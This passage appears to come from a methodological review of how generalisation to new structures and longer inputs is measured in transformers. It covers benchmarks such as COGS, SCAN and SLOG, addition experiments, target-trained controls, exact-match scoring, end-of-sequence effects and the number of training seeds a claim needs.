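| Adjectives | a big dog | 26.0% (13.7) |
| Relative clauses | a mouse that walked | 55.4% (18.2) |
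| Plurals | big dogs | 69.3% (12.7) |
| More verb tenses | will walk | 73.3% (10.2) |
| Two artificial constructions | dogs a1 a bone | 92.4% (1.9) |

The additions made the training set larger, so Moisio and colleagues also enlarged the original set by 60%, using old sentences with different words. Accuracy fell from 2.1% to 1.7%, which rules out size as the explanation.

The verb tenses are a second control. They make the sentences more varied but add no new kind of noun phrase, so they should not help. The gain was 4 points, which is small compared with the differences between seeds, but 12 seeds are too few to rule out an effect. A rough calculation from the standard deviations puts the true change between a loss of 5 points and a gain of 13, which would be nearly as large as the 14 points that plurals added.

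The new notation in these experiments also tests the numbering explanation, because it no longer numbers things by word position. In "Noah ate the cake on the plate", the cake is now number 1, so the training examples do attach phrases to things with that number. Yet accuracy without added variety was still only about 2%.

#### Variety or similarity?

The final step in the table raised accuracy by 19 points, but the artificial constructions closely resemble prepositional phrases. Both "dogs a1 a bone" and "dogs on a mat" have a noun, a linking word and another noun, and only the linking word and its label differ. Perhaps the model needs a few structures similar to the missing one more than it needs many kinds of noun phrase. Moisio and colleagues did not compare equal numbers of similar and dissimilar additions, so their results do not separate the effect of similarity from that of variety.

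They did vary diversity more systematically in their SCAN experiments. They made 120 training sets, most of them about the same size, and trained models with 14 seeds on each. The sets differed in how many invented items they contained of three kinds:

- up to 90 extra verbs
- up to 90 extra verb-phrase patterns, each with its own word, like "opposite" in "jump opposite right"
- up to 16 extra patterns for repeating and reordering three verb phrases.

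One verb and two structures each appeared in training only in their simplest use, and the test put them in longer commands. Accuracy on all three was around 0–3% when training had few other items of the same kind and 60–90% when it had many. The verb was not noticeably easier than the structures. This is good evidence that lexical tests in COGS are easier than structural tests partly because COGS has hundreds of nouns but only a few kinds of noun phrase.

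But each structure in SCAN has its own word, and training includes an example of what that word does. Learning to use the word in longer commands is similar to learning to use a new verb. The equality between lexical and structural tests may not extend to structures without such a signal.

More variety in training doesn't always help. With 90 extra verbs in training, accuracy on the held-out verb fell from 93% to 76% as the number of extra verb-phrase patterns rose from 0 to 90. The amount of data stayed about the same, so each pattern had fewer examples. In SLOG, added variety raised accuracy on subjects with prepositional phrases from almost zero to about 35%, but accuracy on subjects with relative clauses rose only from 0.0% to 1.8%.

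#### How much of each explanation survives

The cake test's structure was absent from training in every row of the table, yet accuracy rose from 2% to 92%. Low variety in the training data therefore explains most of the original failure, and notation explains a smaller part. Transformers can handle the new structure, but they seem to need more varied data than the two tree-building parsers, which scored 78% and 93% with the original training sentences. These conclusions do not depend on whether the test is well posed.

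### Unseen numbers in the other two COGS tests

The other two structural tests of COGS use deeper nesting, and their answers contain numbers that never occur in training. A transformer starts with random values for the token that stands for such a number and never learns when to write it. Moisio and colleagues consider the two tests practically impossible for this reason.

Kim and Linzen considered this problem. They found that only 0.5% of the wrong answers were correct apart from the numbers, and that most of the others ended too early. This shows that the numbers were not the only difficulty, but they may still have contributed to the failures, because a model that has never learned to write the next number may well end its answer instead.

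Wu and colleagues joined several short training sentences into one long example and renumbered the answers to match. This supplied the missing numbers without any deeper nesting, and accuracy on both tests rose sharply. They concluded that long sequences had been the main obstacle. On the version of ReCOGS with position numbers, which includes such joined examples, Bruns measured 40% for deeper phrases and 52% for deeper clauses. Much of the original failure therefore had causes other than depth, though a good deal of difficulty remains. Joining sentences also gives the model longer inputs, later positions and higher numbers all at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

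### Two-digit sums written with three digits

Shintani's addition experiment shows that one score can have several causes. The main model has one layer and reads sums character by character, in the form 49+07=056. It trained on all 10,000 two-digit sums and got 92.0% of them right. When Shintani padded the same sums to three digits, as in 049+007=0056, the model got 0.08% right.

Only the layout has changed. The ones digit of the first number has moved from the second position to the third, and this model learns a separate set of values for each position. The numbers, answers and calculation steps are all familiar, so neither harder arithmetic nor a new arrangement of steps can explain this failure.

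Shintani then repaired this problem, looked for the next one, and found four problems in all. From the second stage on, a matched control received the same amount of extra training data without the content that was supposed to help. The scores in the table are for whole answers. Those for stages 2 to 4 cover genuine three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, a carry into the hundreds, or a carry into the thousands.

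| Stage | What goes wrong | Repair | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Layout | Familiar sums fail in three-digit form | Train on both layouts | 0.08% | 44.3% |
| 2. Carry flag | The hundreds digit only records a carry | Examples aimed at this confusion | 0–1.2% | 2.5–4.5% |
| 3. Recombination | Correct upper digits come with wrong lower ones | Lower digits shown together with the correct upper ones | 31–42% | 54–70% |
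| 4. Tens digit | The tens digit is too low or too high, depending on the carry | Examples that correct the direction of the error | 66–75% | 80–86% |

#### Layout

Training on both layouts helped, but the 44.3% is a score on sums that were now in the training set, which makes it in effect a target-trained control. The model got fewer than half of the three-digit versions right even when they were not new, and its score on the two-digit versions fell to 58.9%, so it was probably too small, or trained too briefly, to learn both layouts well. It still got every genuine three-digit sum wrong if there was no carry into the hundreds.

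Shintani also tried other ways of encoding position, including one that links digits with the same place value. None got more than 0.1% of the familiar sums right in the new layout. Some predicted individual characters better, but an answer counts as wrong if any character is wrong.

#### The carry flag

In a two-digit sum, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 if it does not. A model can get every training sum right by copying that carry into the hundreds column. For 241 + 320, this gives a hundreds digit of 0 instead of 5. Training includes all 200 single-digit steps, but only 0 + 0, with and without a carry, appears in the hundreds column, so the training data don't determine what the model should do with other hundreds digits.

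To check that the model used this shortcut, Shintani compared the scores it gave to the carry digit and to the correct digit. The carry digit scored far higher in the original model, and still did after extra training on familiar sums. After training on examples aimed at the confusion, the correct digit scored higher. In sums without a carry into the hundreds, the model now got the first two digits right 69% of the time, up from almost never. This improvement barely changed the share of whole answers that were correct, because the last two digits were also right in only 5% of those cases.

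#### Recombination

To find out what was still missing, Shintani compared four equal-sized sets of extra data. Examples of the upper digits alone did about as well as the control, and examples of the lower digits alone helped somewhat. Examples that showed the lower digits together with the correct upper digits helped most, both in the original model and in a larger one with two layers.

The control at this stage already scored 31% to 42%, about ten times the repaired model's score in the previous stage. The four stages are therefore separate experiments with different starting points, not one model's progress from 0% to over 80%.

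#### The tens digit

At least 95% of the larger model's remaining wrong answers with two correct upper digits were wrong only in the tens digit. That digit was usually too low when the tens column had no carry and too high when it had one. With examples that corrected this, accuracy on sums that carry into the thousands rose from 66.4% to 82.2%, and the repaired model beat the control with 9 of 10 seeds. The tens errors became smaller but did not disappear.

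Only the recombination stage resembles what people usually mean by a structural failure, because there the model produces the right parts but does not put them together. The final scores are not evidence of structural generalisation, because the repairs teach the model about upper digits that two-digit sums do not have. The model therefore did not reach 82.2% by learning from two-digit sums alone.

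### A checklist for scores near zero

The first check is a target-trained control, which trains the model on the held-out structures. If the model still fails, the novelty of those structures is not the main problem. If it succeeds, something about them was too new, and the following checks help find out what.

1. Did the model learn its training data? Two of Shintani's models had scored only 42.9% and 9.4% on the two-digit sums, so their failures on other sums say little about generalisation. The control is to report accuracy on familiar structures for every run, and to train for longer where it is low. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) counts only runs of its standard transformer that reached at least 95% at both nesting depths used in training. These runs still fell towards chance as soon as the inputs were deeper, and poor training cannot explain that.

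2. Did training use every position that the test uses? Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained one-layer models to copy the token just before the last one, a task with no nesting or grammar at all. Training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens. Models that learn separate values for each position were perfect on those lengths and got about 7% right on longer ones, where guessing gives 5%. Training never changes the values for positions it doesn't reach. With rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, accuracy was still 83% at 48 tokens. One can also keep the learned positions and give training inputs random position numbers from the whole range that the test needs.

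3. Does the correct answer contain symbols that never occurred in training answers? A search of the training set will tell. If it does, the remedy is to supply those symbols in familiar structures, as Wu and colleagues did by joining sentences, or to design the task so that larger inputs need no new symbols. Altabaa and colleagues took the second route when they tested models on inputs up to eight times as long as any in training. The same check applies to input symbols.

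4. Has the layout changed along with the structure? Shintani's control was to put familiar content into the new layout, and the model failed before it met any harder sums. One can also change only the layout of the answers. In SLOG questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", models often wrote the question mark that stands for the unknown person twice, once wrongly in the place of the jacket. This happened in 63.2% of the answers. When Moisio and colleagues changed the order of the statements in the answers so that the jacket came first, it happened in 18.1%. The questions and their meanings were the same.

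5. Are deeper inputs also longer? If so, the control is to vary depth at a fixed length. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment with nested plans that always have 48 subgoals and 194 tokens. The models had to predict only the 48 labels at the closing brackets, so the amount of output was fixed too. The depth they could handle still followed the depth of the training plans, whether they had 2 layers or 12. One can also make the deeper input shorter. A small transformer in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) had trained on nesting depths of 0 and 1. It got every flat input of 1,000 tokens right, but failed on `((id))`, which has only five. Length cannot be the reason there, and after training with deeper nesting the same kind of model handled depths of up to 7. It then did worse on long inputs.

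## How should the gap between familiar and new structures be measured?

Models rarely score exactly zero on new structures. More often, a model gets nearly all familiar structures right and some of the new ones, and researchers report the raw gap, which is accuracy on familiar structures minus accuracy on new ones. If the questions about new structures are harder, even a model trained on both kinds will show a gap.

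*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying such gaps in practical applications, gives the example of finding wheat heads in photographs of fields, with training photographs from Europe and test photographs from North America. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, its heads are harder to pick out, and even a model trained on North American photographs would make more errors. The raw gap would then exaggerate the effect of changing continents. Bracket strings and sentences pose the same problem, because deeper structures usually take more steps to process.

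### Difficulty and shortfall

Researchers can split a raw gap into parts by using a target-trained control, a model whose training data includes the held-out structures. One part, the shortfall, is the control's accuracy on the new structures minus the original model's.

In an invented example, a model trained on shallow sentences gets 98% of unseen shallow sentences right and 52% of deep ones, a raw gap of 46 points. A control also trained on deep sentences gets 90% of the deep ones right. Accuracy is therefore 8 points lower on deep sentences (98 − 90) even when they are not new, and the other 38 points of the gap (90 − 52) are the shortfall. Only the shortfall is evidence about generalisation. If the control had scored 55% on deep sentences, difficulty would have accounted for 43 of the 46 points.

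Both outcomes occur with real data. On the wheat photographs, a control trained on a mixture of both continents scored 63.3%, while the model trained without North American fields scored 49.6%, 13.7 points lower. *WILDS* also describes models that predict whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Performance differed greatly between race groups and between places, but training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help, so unfamiliarity could not be the cause.

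The control can train on the new structures alone or on a mixture of new and familiar ones. Training on the new ones alone requires a lot of such data, which is often impossible to collect with photographs but easy to generate with a program. The mixture is still usually the better comparison, because the claim is normally that one model can handle both kinds. However, learning both may lower the control's score. If the control in the example got only 95% of the shallow sentences right, then 3 of the 8 points would come from having to learn both kinds and 5 from the greater difficulty of the deep ones.

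For a fair comparison, the control's training set should stay the same size, with examples of the new structures replacing some of the original ones, and must not include the test items. The control also needs enough of these new examples, since one trained on only ten deep sentences may do no better than the original model. Researchers should tune the control's settings as carefully as the original model's. For its controls, *WILDS* reused settings that suited the shifted data, which made its gaps slightly too small.

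#### What the control cannot separate

A shortfall shows that training on the new structures would have helped, but it does not identify what the model lacked. Deep sentences may also bring in new word positions, longer answers and unfamiliar symbols, and the control is trained on all of these at once. Controls trained on only some of these features can narrow down the cause. If a third model, trained on long but shallow sentences, got 75% of the deep ones right, length would account for 23 of the 38 points, leaving 15 for depth. This division is approximate, because training on long sentences might help less if the model had already been trained on deep ones.

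The control is also trained on the right answers. If the original training data fitted two rules, as in the cake test, part of the shortfall comes from information missing from that data, and no learner could make up that part without an assumption. A control with a high score may have learned the added structures one by one, so the score doesn't show that it would handle another new structure.

Statistical methods for explaining a drop in performance cannot replace the control. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a rise in error into three parts: a larger proportion of hard examples of kinds that were common in training, a changed relation between inputs and answers, and poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training. In the cake test, no test sentence could have occurred in training, and the rule for the answers is the same. The method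 therefore assigns the whole gap to the third part, whether the sentences are difficult or merely new.

### Longer answers look worse

Exact match requires every token to be right, so longer answers score lower at the same per-token accuracy. If a model gets each token right with probability 99% and its errors are independent, it gets 0.99^20, or 82%, of 20-token answers right and 0.99^100, or 37%, of 100-token answers. A test with familiar answers of 20 tokens and new answers of 100 would therefore show a raw gap of 45 points, even though the model's per-token accuracy is the same on both.

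A control would also lose points on the long answers, so this effect counts as difficulty and does not change the shortfall. Without a control, one can convert each score into an error rate per token, 1 − a^(1/n), where a is the exact-match accuracy and n is the answer length. In the example, this rate is 1% for both lengths.

The conversion formula assumes independent errors, and studies of large language models suggest that this can make it overestimate or underestimate accuracy on long outputs. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier steps in a repetitive task affect the error rate of later ones. It fits its results with an error rate that grows with length, so accuracy can collapse suddenly. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the formula underestimates the reliability of long answers, which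 depends on a few decisive tokens. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) calls the formula naive and allows errors to be correlated.

*Correct Choices, Failed Sequences* (2026) multiplies together the shares of correct tokens at each position and compares the product with the exact-match score. Suppose that answers have two tokens and each is right 90% of the time. The exact-match score is 81% if the errors are independent, 90% if they always occur in the same answers, and 80% if they never do. A score well above the product means that the errors cluster in a minority of answers, as one would expect if the model fails on particular structures rather than at random.

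Token accuracy is a risky replacement for exact match. Researchers often measure it by giving the model the correct answer up to each token, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions. Easy tokens such as punctuation also raise the score. But token accuracy can show progress that exact match misses. When Shintani tested familiar sums in the three-digit layout, two alternative position encodings raised token accuracy from 20.1% to 33.2% and 35.7%, while exact match stayed below 0.1%.

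### Guessing, and the size of a gap

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no task, so a model that falls from 99% to 60% ends only 10 points above chance. Altabaa and colleagues correct for guessing with the formula (a − b) ÷ (1 − b), where a is the model's accuracy and b is the accuracy of guessing. Guessing then scores 0% and perfect performance 100%, so the fall is from 98% to 20%. On this scale, the standard networks that scored 47% to 54% on Geiger and colleagues' three-way task would score about 20% to 31%. A score clearly below zero suggests that the model is consistently following a different rule.

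For addition and bracket tasks, where the answer is a whole sequence, Altabaa and colleagues set b to zero. This is reasonable when a random sequence is almost never right, but random guessing isn't always the relevant baseline. In the word-labelling version of the cake test, a program that ignored context scored 92%, so a transformer that only matched that score would not have shown that it could handle the new structure.

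The size of a gap also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a share of the higher score. With ten attempts per problem, the gap at Voigt and colleagues' syntax radius was 11.1 points in the main experiment and 2.1 in the one without duplicate programs, but the relative gap was twice as large in the second. Accuracy in the second experiment was below 4%, so the absolute gap had to be small, and a few more correct answers could have changed the relative gap a lot. Papers should report both accuracies so that readers can calculate either gap.

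### Right content, wrong ending

A transformer usually ends its answer by producing an end-of-sequence token. To get an exact match, it has to produce the right content and stop in the right place. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, measured the content separately by blocking the end token and cutting off the output at the correct answer's length.

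They trained transformers on SCAN commands with short action sequences and tested them on commands with longer ones. The table gives the median exact-match accuracy over five runs for some of the cut-offs between short and long.

| Length cut-off (actions) | Model decides when to stop | True length supplied | True length supplied, and no end token in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0% | 53% | 58% |
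| 26 | 0% | 76% | 82% |
| 36 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 0% | 97% | 100% |

At a cut-off of 36, the content was entirely right in the median run, although one would conclude from the usual score that the model had learned nothing about longer commands. Leaving the end token out of training brought a small further improvement. The improvement was much larger for an older type of network, whose accuracy at a cut-off of 22 rose from 18% to 61% with the true length supplied both times. Newman and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the end makes networks track length in a way that fails on longer sequences.

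The split at 22 actions also introduces a new structure in the test set. About 80% of the test commands include a pattern such as "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions by itself and so cannot occur in training. Some of the remaining failures may come from this missing pattern rather than from length.

However, supplying the true length reveals part of the answer. "Walk around left thrice" means repeating the pair "turn left, walk" 12 times. A model that repeats these two actions until it is cut off at the true length will be right without having counted to three. Newman and colleagues saw the older networks complete such commands by repeating their last few actions. In Valle and Reid's deepest-path task, supplying the length would reveal the nesting depth, which is the property the test varies.

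#### A task with almost no content

Cheng (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, found a clear error in when a model stops writing. The model reads a string of zeros and ones and has to write the more common symbol as many times as the string is long. It was perfect on strings of up to 10 symbols and scored zero on strings of 41 to 50 and 91 to 100. When the true length was supplied, it scored 93% and 90% on the two longer ranges. When Cheng asked for the symbol only once, a model scored 98% and 92%, which confirms that finding the right symbol was not the main problem.

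These corrected scores are slightly too high because, once the length is known, a model that picks one of the two symbols at random and repeats it will be right about half the time. Correcting for chance lowers them from 93% and 90% to 86% and 80%.

Stopping errors did not explain most of the failures in Cheng's thesis. Cheng trained models on 137 tasks that a program had built from basic operations, and average accuracy on longer strings was close to zero. Supplying the length helped only with tasks that nested these operations six deep, whose answers were unusually repetitive. Cheng estimates that the content was right and the ending wrong in 13% of cases. The thesis also describes the training data inconsistently. One chapter gives lengths of 21 to 30, but another treats strings of up to 20 symbols as familiar. Strings of more than 40 symbols are new either way, but it is unclear how far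 they are from the training lengths.

Which score to report depends on the claim. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if the end token is also in the right place. This is the right standard for a system that has to work unaided, since it must be able to stop without help. But anyone who concludes from such a score that a model can't handle a new structure should also report its score when it is given the correct output length.

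### Designs that separate the causes

A grid separates the effects of length and structure by testing each combination of familiar or new length with familiar or new structure. *ORION* (2026) uses one for simulated paper folding. The training sheets are 4 or 6 cells wide and folded one to four times, and the test sheets are 8 cells wide, folded five to eight times, or both. Valle and Reid's separate results for length and depth come from a finer grid.

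The combined test is useful because the combined effect is not always the sum of the separate effects. On one set of satellite images in *WILDS*, differences in performance between regions appeared only when the images came from a different period than the training images. Some combinations may be impossible. For example, a string with eight bracket pairs cannot have a depth of 20. Interpreting a low score in one cell of the grid still requires a target-trained control, because that combination may be harder even for a model trained on it.

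#### Accuracy against distance

An average over many new inputs can hide how far beyond its training data a model generalises. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* trains on lengths below 20 and averages accuracy over nine lengths, from 20 to 60 in steps of five. A model that was perfect up to length 35 and always wrong after that would average 44%, the same as a model that got 44% right at every length.

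A plot of accuracy against distance from the training data shows the difference. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) plots token accuracy at a series of lengths, from 31 to 255 for simple expressions, and shades the lengths used in training. It tests all models on the same examples at each length, so differences between models cannot come from the choice of examples. For structures with no natural scale, a distance such as the one on Voigt and colleagues' maps can replace length.

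The shape of the curve can suggest why accuracy falls, but it does not establish the cause. A constant error rate per token produces a gradual decline, so a sudden drop at the edge of the training range suggests that something else was new there, such as an untrained position. Accumulating errors can also produce a sudden drop. Altabaa and colleagues summarise a curve by the largest size up to which a single trained model's accuracy, corrected for chance, stays above 90% at every test size.

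#### Conditional scores

A conditional score is the accuracy on one part of an answer among answers in which another part is correct, and it helps locate errors. For three-digit sums, exact match equals the share of answers with the correct top two digits multiplied by the share of those answers in which the rest is also correct.

Shintani's last repair, which targeted the tens digit, shows how useful this is. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the control got the top two digits right in 89.4% of its answers and the repaired model in 89.3%. Of those answers, 78.8% were entirely right for the control and 89.3% for the repaired model. The improvement in exact match, from 70.6% to 79.7%, therefore came entirely from the lower digits.

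Conditional scores can mislead when few answers meet the condition. In the earlier carry-flag experiment, on sums that carry into the thousands, the share of entirely correct answers rose from 1.2% in the control to 2.5% in the repaired model. But among answers with correct upper digits, the share that also had correct lower digits fell from 42% to 8%. Only about 100 of the control's 5,000 answers had correct upper digits, compared with about 1,500 of the repaired model's. On sums that carry into the hundreds, the control's conditional score of 14.3% comes from one correct answer out of seven. A paper that gives a conditional score should therefore also give the number of answers it is based on.

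### Averages and worst cases

All the scores so far are averages over a chosen set of inputs. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that a good average is the wrong goal for tasks with definite rules. They recommend exact learning, which requires the right answer on every valid input. This is equivalent to doing well under the worst possible choice of test distribution.

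György and colleagues give the example of comparing two binary numbers. One rule checks whether the left number is larger than the right, and another checks whether it is at least as large. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in a million pairs of random 20-digit binary numbers. A random test of 1,000 pairs has only a 0.1% chance of including such a case, so a model that had learned the wrong rule would almost certainly score 100%. György and colleagues also prove that no learner can reliably tell the rules apart without something like a million random examples, so adding training data is not an easy solution.

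Researchers who know which inputs plausible rules disagree on can test those inputs directly. A hundred pairs of equal numbers would expose the wrong rule, just as the cake test exposes the nearest-noun rule.

Exact learning is the right standard for the claim that a model computes a rule on all inputs, but it is too strict for more modest claims. A single genuine error refutes the claim about all inputs, but does not show that the model fails to generalise. György and colleagues trained a transformer to write out its reasoning on logic problems. It correctly answered all problems from the same generator as the training data and 99.9% of those from a different generator. This is a failure by their standard, but it is strong evidence that what the model learned carries over from one generator to the other.

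A practical compromise is to report both the average score and the lowest score among the structural categories. The two can differ widely, as on a set of online comments in *WILDS*, where models averaged 92.2% overall but only 56.0% on the worst-scoring group. However, the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 categories with 100 test items each, its lowest score will typically be about 84%. Testing the model on new items from the lowest-scoring category will show whether the weakness is real.

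### No errors in a thousand

Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 test items. If its true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^1000. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%, so one can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of items. The two comparison rules disagree on one item in a million, so showing that errors are rarer than that would take about three million items with no mistakes.

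The limit applies only to the distribution that the items came from. If the 1,000 items cover ten nesting depths equally, there are only 100 for each depth, and the limit for any one depth is about 3%. The test gives no limit for an eleventh depth. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. If they are variations on ten sentence patterns, and the model gets each pattern either always right or always wrong, the test gives only about as much information as ten independent items.

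The same arithmetic applies to failure. If a model gets all 1,000 items wrong, its accuracy on inputs of that kind is probably below 0.3%. It might still handle the same structure in shorter sentences or with a different answer format.

More test items can lower the limit but never bring it to zero, unless they include every possible input. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies transformers whose calculations can be converted into readable Python code, and uses a formal verifier to check whether that code is correct. Verification takes so much computation that these checks only cover small sets of possible inputs. For inputs of unlimited length, the alternative is a proof. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) proves that a trained system correctly simulates Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of computers, for any input length and any number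 of steps.

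## How many training runs does a claim need?

Most papers make claims about a training recipe. Testing one trained model on enough items can measure its accuracy very precisely, but it can't show what the same recipe would produce with another seed. The seed rarely matters on familiar data, because all runs end up near 100%, but it can matter a great deal on new structures. In Qin and colleagues' experiments with English questions, runs of the same recipe ended at either 0% or 100%.

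Training changes a model's parameters only to reduce its errors on the training examples. Many parameter settings get those examples right, and once a model has reached one of them, further training does little to move it to another. Which one it reaches depends partly on the starting parameters and the order of the examples. A larger test on familiar data would not reveal which setting a run had reached, since every run would pass it.

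### Ten attempts at 100-digit addition

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained 25-million-parameter transformers on sums of up to 40 digits and tested them on sums of up to 100. They wrote the ones digit first and put a letter before each digit to show which digits belong together. They also used a positional encoding that learns how attention should depend on distance, and gave the training inputs random position numbers so that no position in the test would be new. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of the 100-digit sums right.

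Ten runs used the same data order but different starting parameters. All had almost no training error after 10,000 of the 50,000 steps, and all were perfect on sums of the lengths seen in training. On longer sums, accuracy varied widely between runs and rose and fell during training.

Exact match probably exaggerates some of these differences, because small differences in accuracy per digit add up over 100 digits. Zhou and colleagues found that over 90% of the errors on 100-digit sums were single-digit mistakes. But they excluded two runs from that count because those runs scored close to zero, which occasional wrong digits cannot explain.

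Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of starting parameters with five data orders to separate these two sources of chance. Accuracy varied between data orders even when the starting parameters were the same, so neither source alone determines the result. Some sets of starting parameters did well with almost any data order, but it is hard to estimate how common such sets are because the 15 runs include only three.

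A model with 268 million parameters did not vary noticeably less. Weight decay, which keeps parameters small, made success slightly more likely at some settings but not reliable.

The paper's title describes these results well. Its main graph is less helpful, because it compares the best of ten runs with figures three earlier papers reported for their own methods. If a recipe works 20% of the time, the best of ten runs will succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10), so a best-of-ten curve can make an unreliable recipe look perfect.

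### Does the variation persist?

Later studies, including Cai and colleagues' work on addition with helper tasks, found similar variation. In the most thorough, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 models of each size on addition and 250 on counting from one number to another. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. The groups remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so the all-or-nothing score had not created them.

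The chance of success depended on the task and model size. On counting, all one-layer models failed on longer sequences despite near-perfect accuracy on familiar ones. The group of failed runs disappeared at the largest sizes on counting, but some runs still failed at those sizes on addition.

Changing the training recipe can also remove most of the variation between seeds. When Valle and Reid withheld every second nesting depth, models that wrote out intermediate steps averaged 64.6% on the missing depths, with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. With gaps added to the position numbers and some steps skipped at random, the average rose to 98.8% and the standard deviation fell to 0.9 points.

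Failure can be as consistent as success. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* reports that models failed on longer strings across seeds for languages where its theory predicts failure. The results cover only the five best seeds for each language, presumably those with the highest accuracy on longer strings. This makes the failures more convincing, because even the best runs failed.

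### One success in 135 runs

Altabaa and colleagues tested length generalisation on many tasks. They trained each model on inputs of five sizes from 8 to 32, then tested it on 1,024 examples at each of those sizes and at each of 14 larger sizes up to 256. For every task, they combined three model sizes with nine positional encodings and trained each of the 27 configurations with five seeds, for a total of 135 runs. A run passes if its accuracy, corrected for guessing where necessary, is at least 90% at every size. A task counts as solved if at least one run passes.

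In one-hop induction, one of the tasks, the model must find the previous occurrence of a sequence's last symbol and output the symbol that followed it. At least one run passed in 5 of the 27 configurations. Each configuration had five seeds, so between 5 and 25 of the 135 runs passed, or 4% to 19%.

Another task uses strings with one kind of bracket and no limit on nesting depth. At each position the model has to give every token that could legally come next. Only one training run passed, a single seed of a four-layer model with no positional encoding and a special token at the start of the input.

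That success is too consistent to be sampling error. A model with a true accuracy of 88% would reach 90% on 1,024 examples only about 2% of the time, and would practically never do so at 14 new sizes in a row. The run therefore shows that a small transformer trained on up to 32 bracket pairs can handle 256. This suits the paper's purpose, because most of the theories it tests concern whether a transformer exists that solves a task at every size.

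Finding a general solution in at least one of 135 runs does not show that the training recipe is reliable. If each run has a 1% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one of 135 runs succeeds is 1 − 0.99^135, or about 74%. A recipe that fails 99% of the time would therefore usually get the task labelled "solved". With only five runs, the chance of at least one success would be about 5%.

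The paper shows the effect of a wider search. In one experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained and tested models on inputs of the same size, using a single architecture with rotary encoding. These models solved the bracket task only up to 64 pairs, so they graded the task as hard. In the length experiment they graded it as easy, although those models had trained on no more than 32 pairs. The search in the length experiment included 27 configurations, and the one that worked was not in the same-size experiment.

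A single success is also weak evidence about why it happened. Altabaa and colleagues observe that only models without positional encoding succeeded on this task. Six of the 27 configurations lack positional encoding, so even if it made no difference, a lone success would fall among those six 22% of the time. A simple counting procedure is known to solve the task, which makes their explanation more plausible, but more runs would be much better evidence.

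### What a handful of runs can show

The successful bracket configuration passed with one of five seeds, which suggests a success rate of 20%. But the result is reasonably compatible with any true rate in the 95% interval, which runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Five runs would produce at least one success only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower end, and at most one success only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper end.

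| Successful runs | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.5–72% |
| 5 of 5 | 48–100% |
| 0 of 20 | 0–17% |
| 20 of 20 | 83–100% |

A few failed runs are no more informative than a few successful ones. All five of Kim and Linzen's transformers got every cake sentence wrong, but a training recipe that succeeds half the time would produce five failures in a row about 3% of the time. Wu and colleagues' 20 runs on the original data, which also averaged 0%, reduce the upper limit on the success rate to 17%.

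Even the interval of 0.5% to 72% is too favourable to the bracket configuration, because nobody would have singled it out if it had not succeeded. Across all 135 runs, the interval for the average success rate is 0.02% to 4.1%. Measuring the configuration's own reliability would require training it again with new seeds and excluding the original success.

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. One successful run is enough to show that a recipe can work. To claim that it works at least 90% of the time, one needs 29 successes without a failure, because a recipe with a lower success rate would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time. To claim a success rate of at least 95%, one needs 59 successes without a failure.

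Comparisons between recipes also take many runs. If one recipe works 50% of the time and another 80%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard significance test requires about 39 runs of each. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives an example with scores that vary more smoothly, from a much larger model with 35 billion parameters. Changing only the seed moved accuracy by 7.7 points. Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, and the paper estimates about 11 seeds per recipe for an effect of 6.3 points and about 40 for an effect of 3.2.

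All these figures assume that the runs are independent and vary in everything the claim covers. If ten runs use the same data in the same order, as in one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the success rate applies only to that data in that order.

### Averages that describe no run

Suppose that seven of ten runs score 100% on new structures and three score 0%. The mean is 70% and the standard deviation is 48 points. No run scores close to 70%, but many readers will take "70 ± 48" to mean that a typical run does.

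Zhao and colleagues trained models on English questions with 80 seeds per configuration. On one mixture of training data, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer models reached 100% and some ended at 0%. The two groups could have the same mean, even though the three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and most of the six-layer models had learned one rule or the other.

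In the counting task, average accuracy rose steadily with model width among runs that scored at least 50%. But the share of runs that succeeded fell at first, so the average over all runs fell and then rose. That average alone could wrongly suggest that medium-sized models were worse at counting.

A large standard deviation at least shows that results vary widely between runs. On the largest groups of sibling brackets, Valle and Reid report 23.9 ± 24.3 for models that only give answers, a range that extends below zero. A median can hide failures completely. If three of five runs score 100% and the other two score zero, the median is still 100%.

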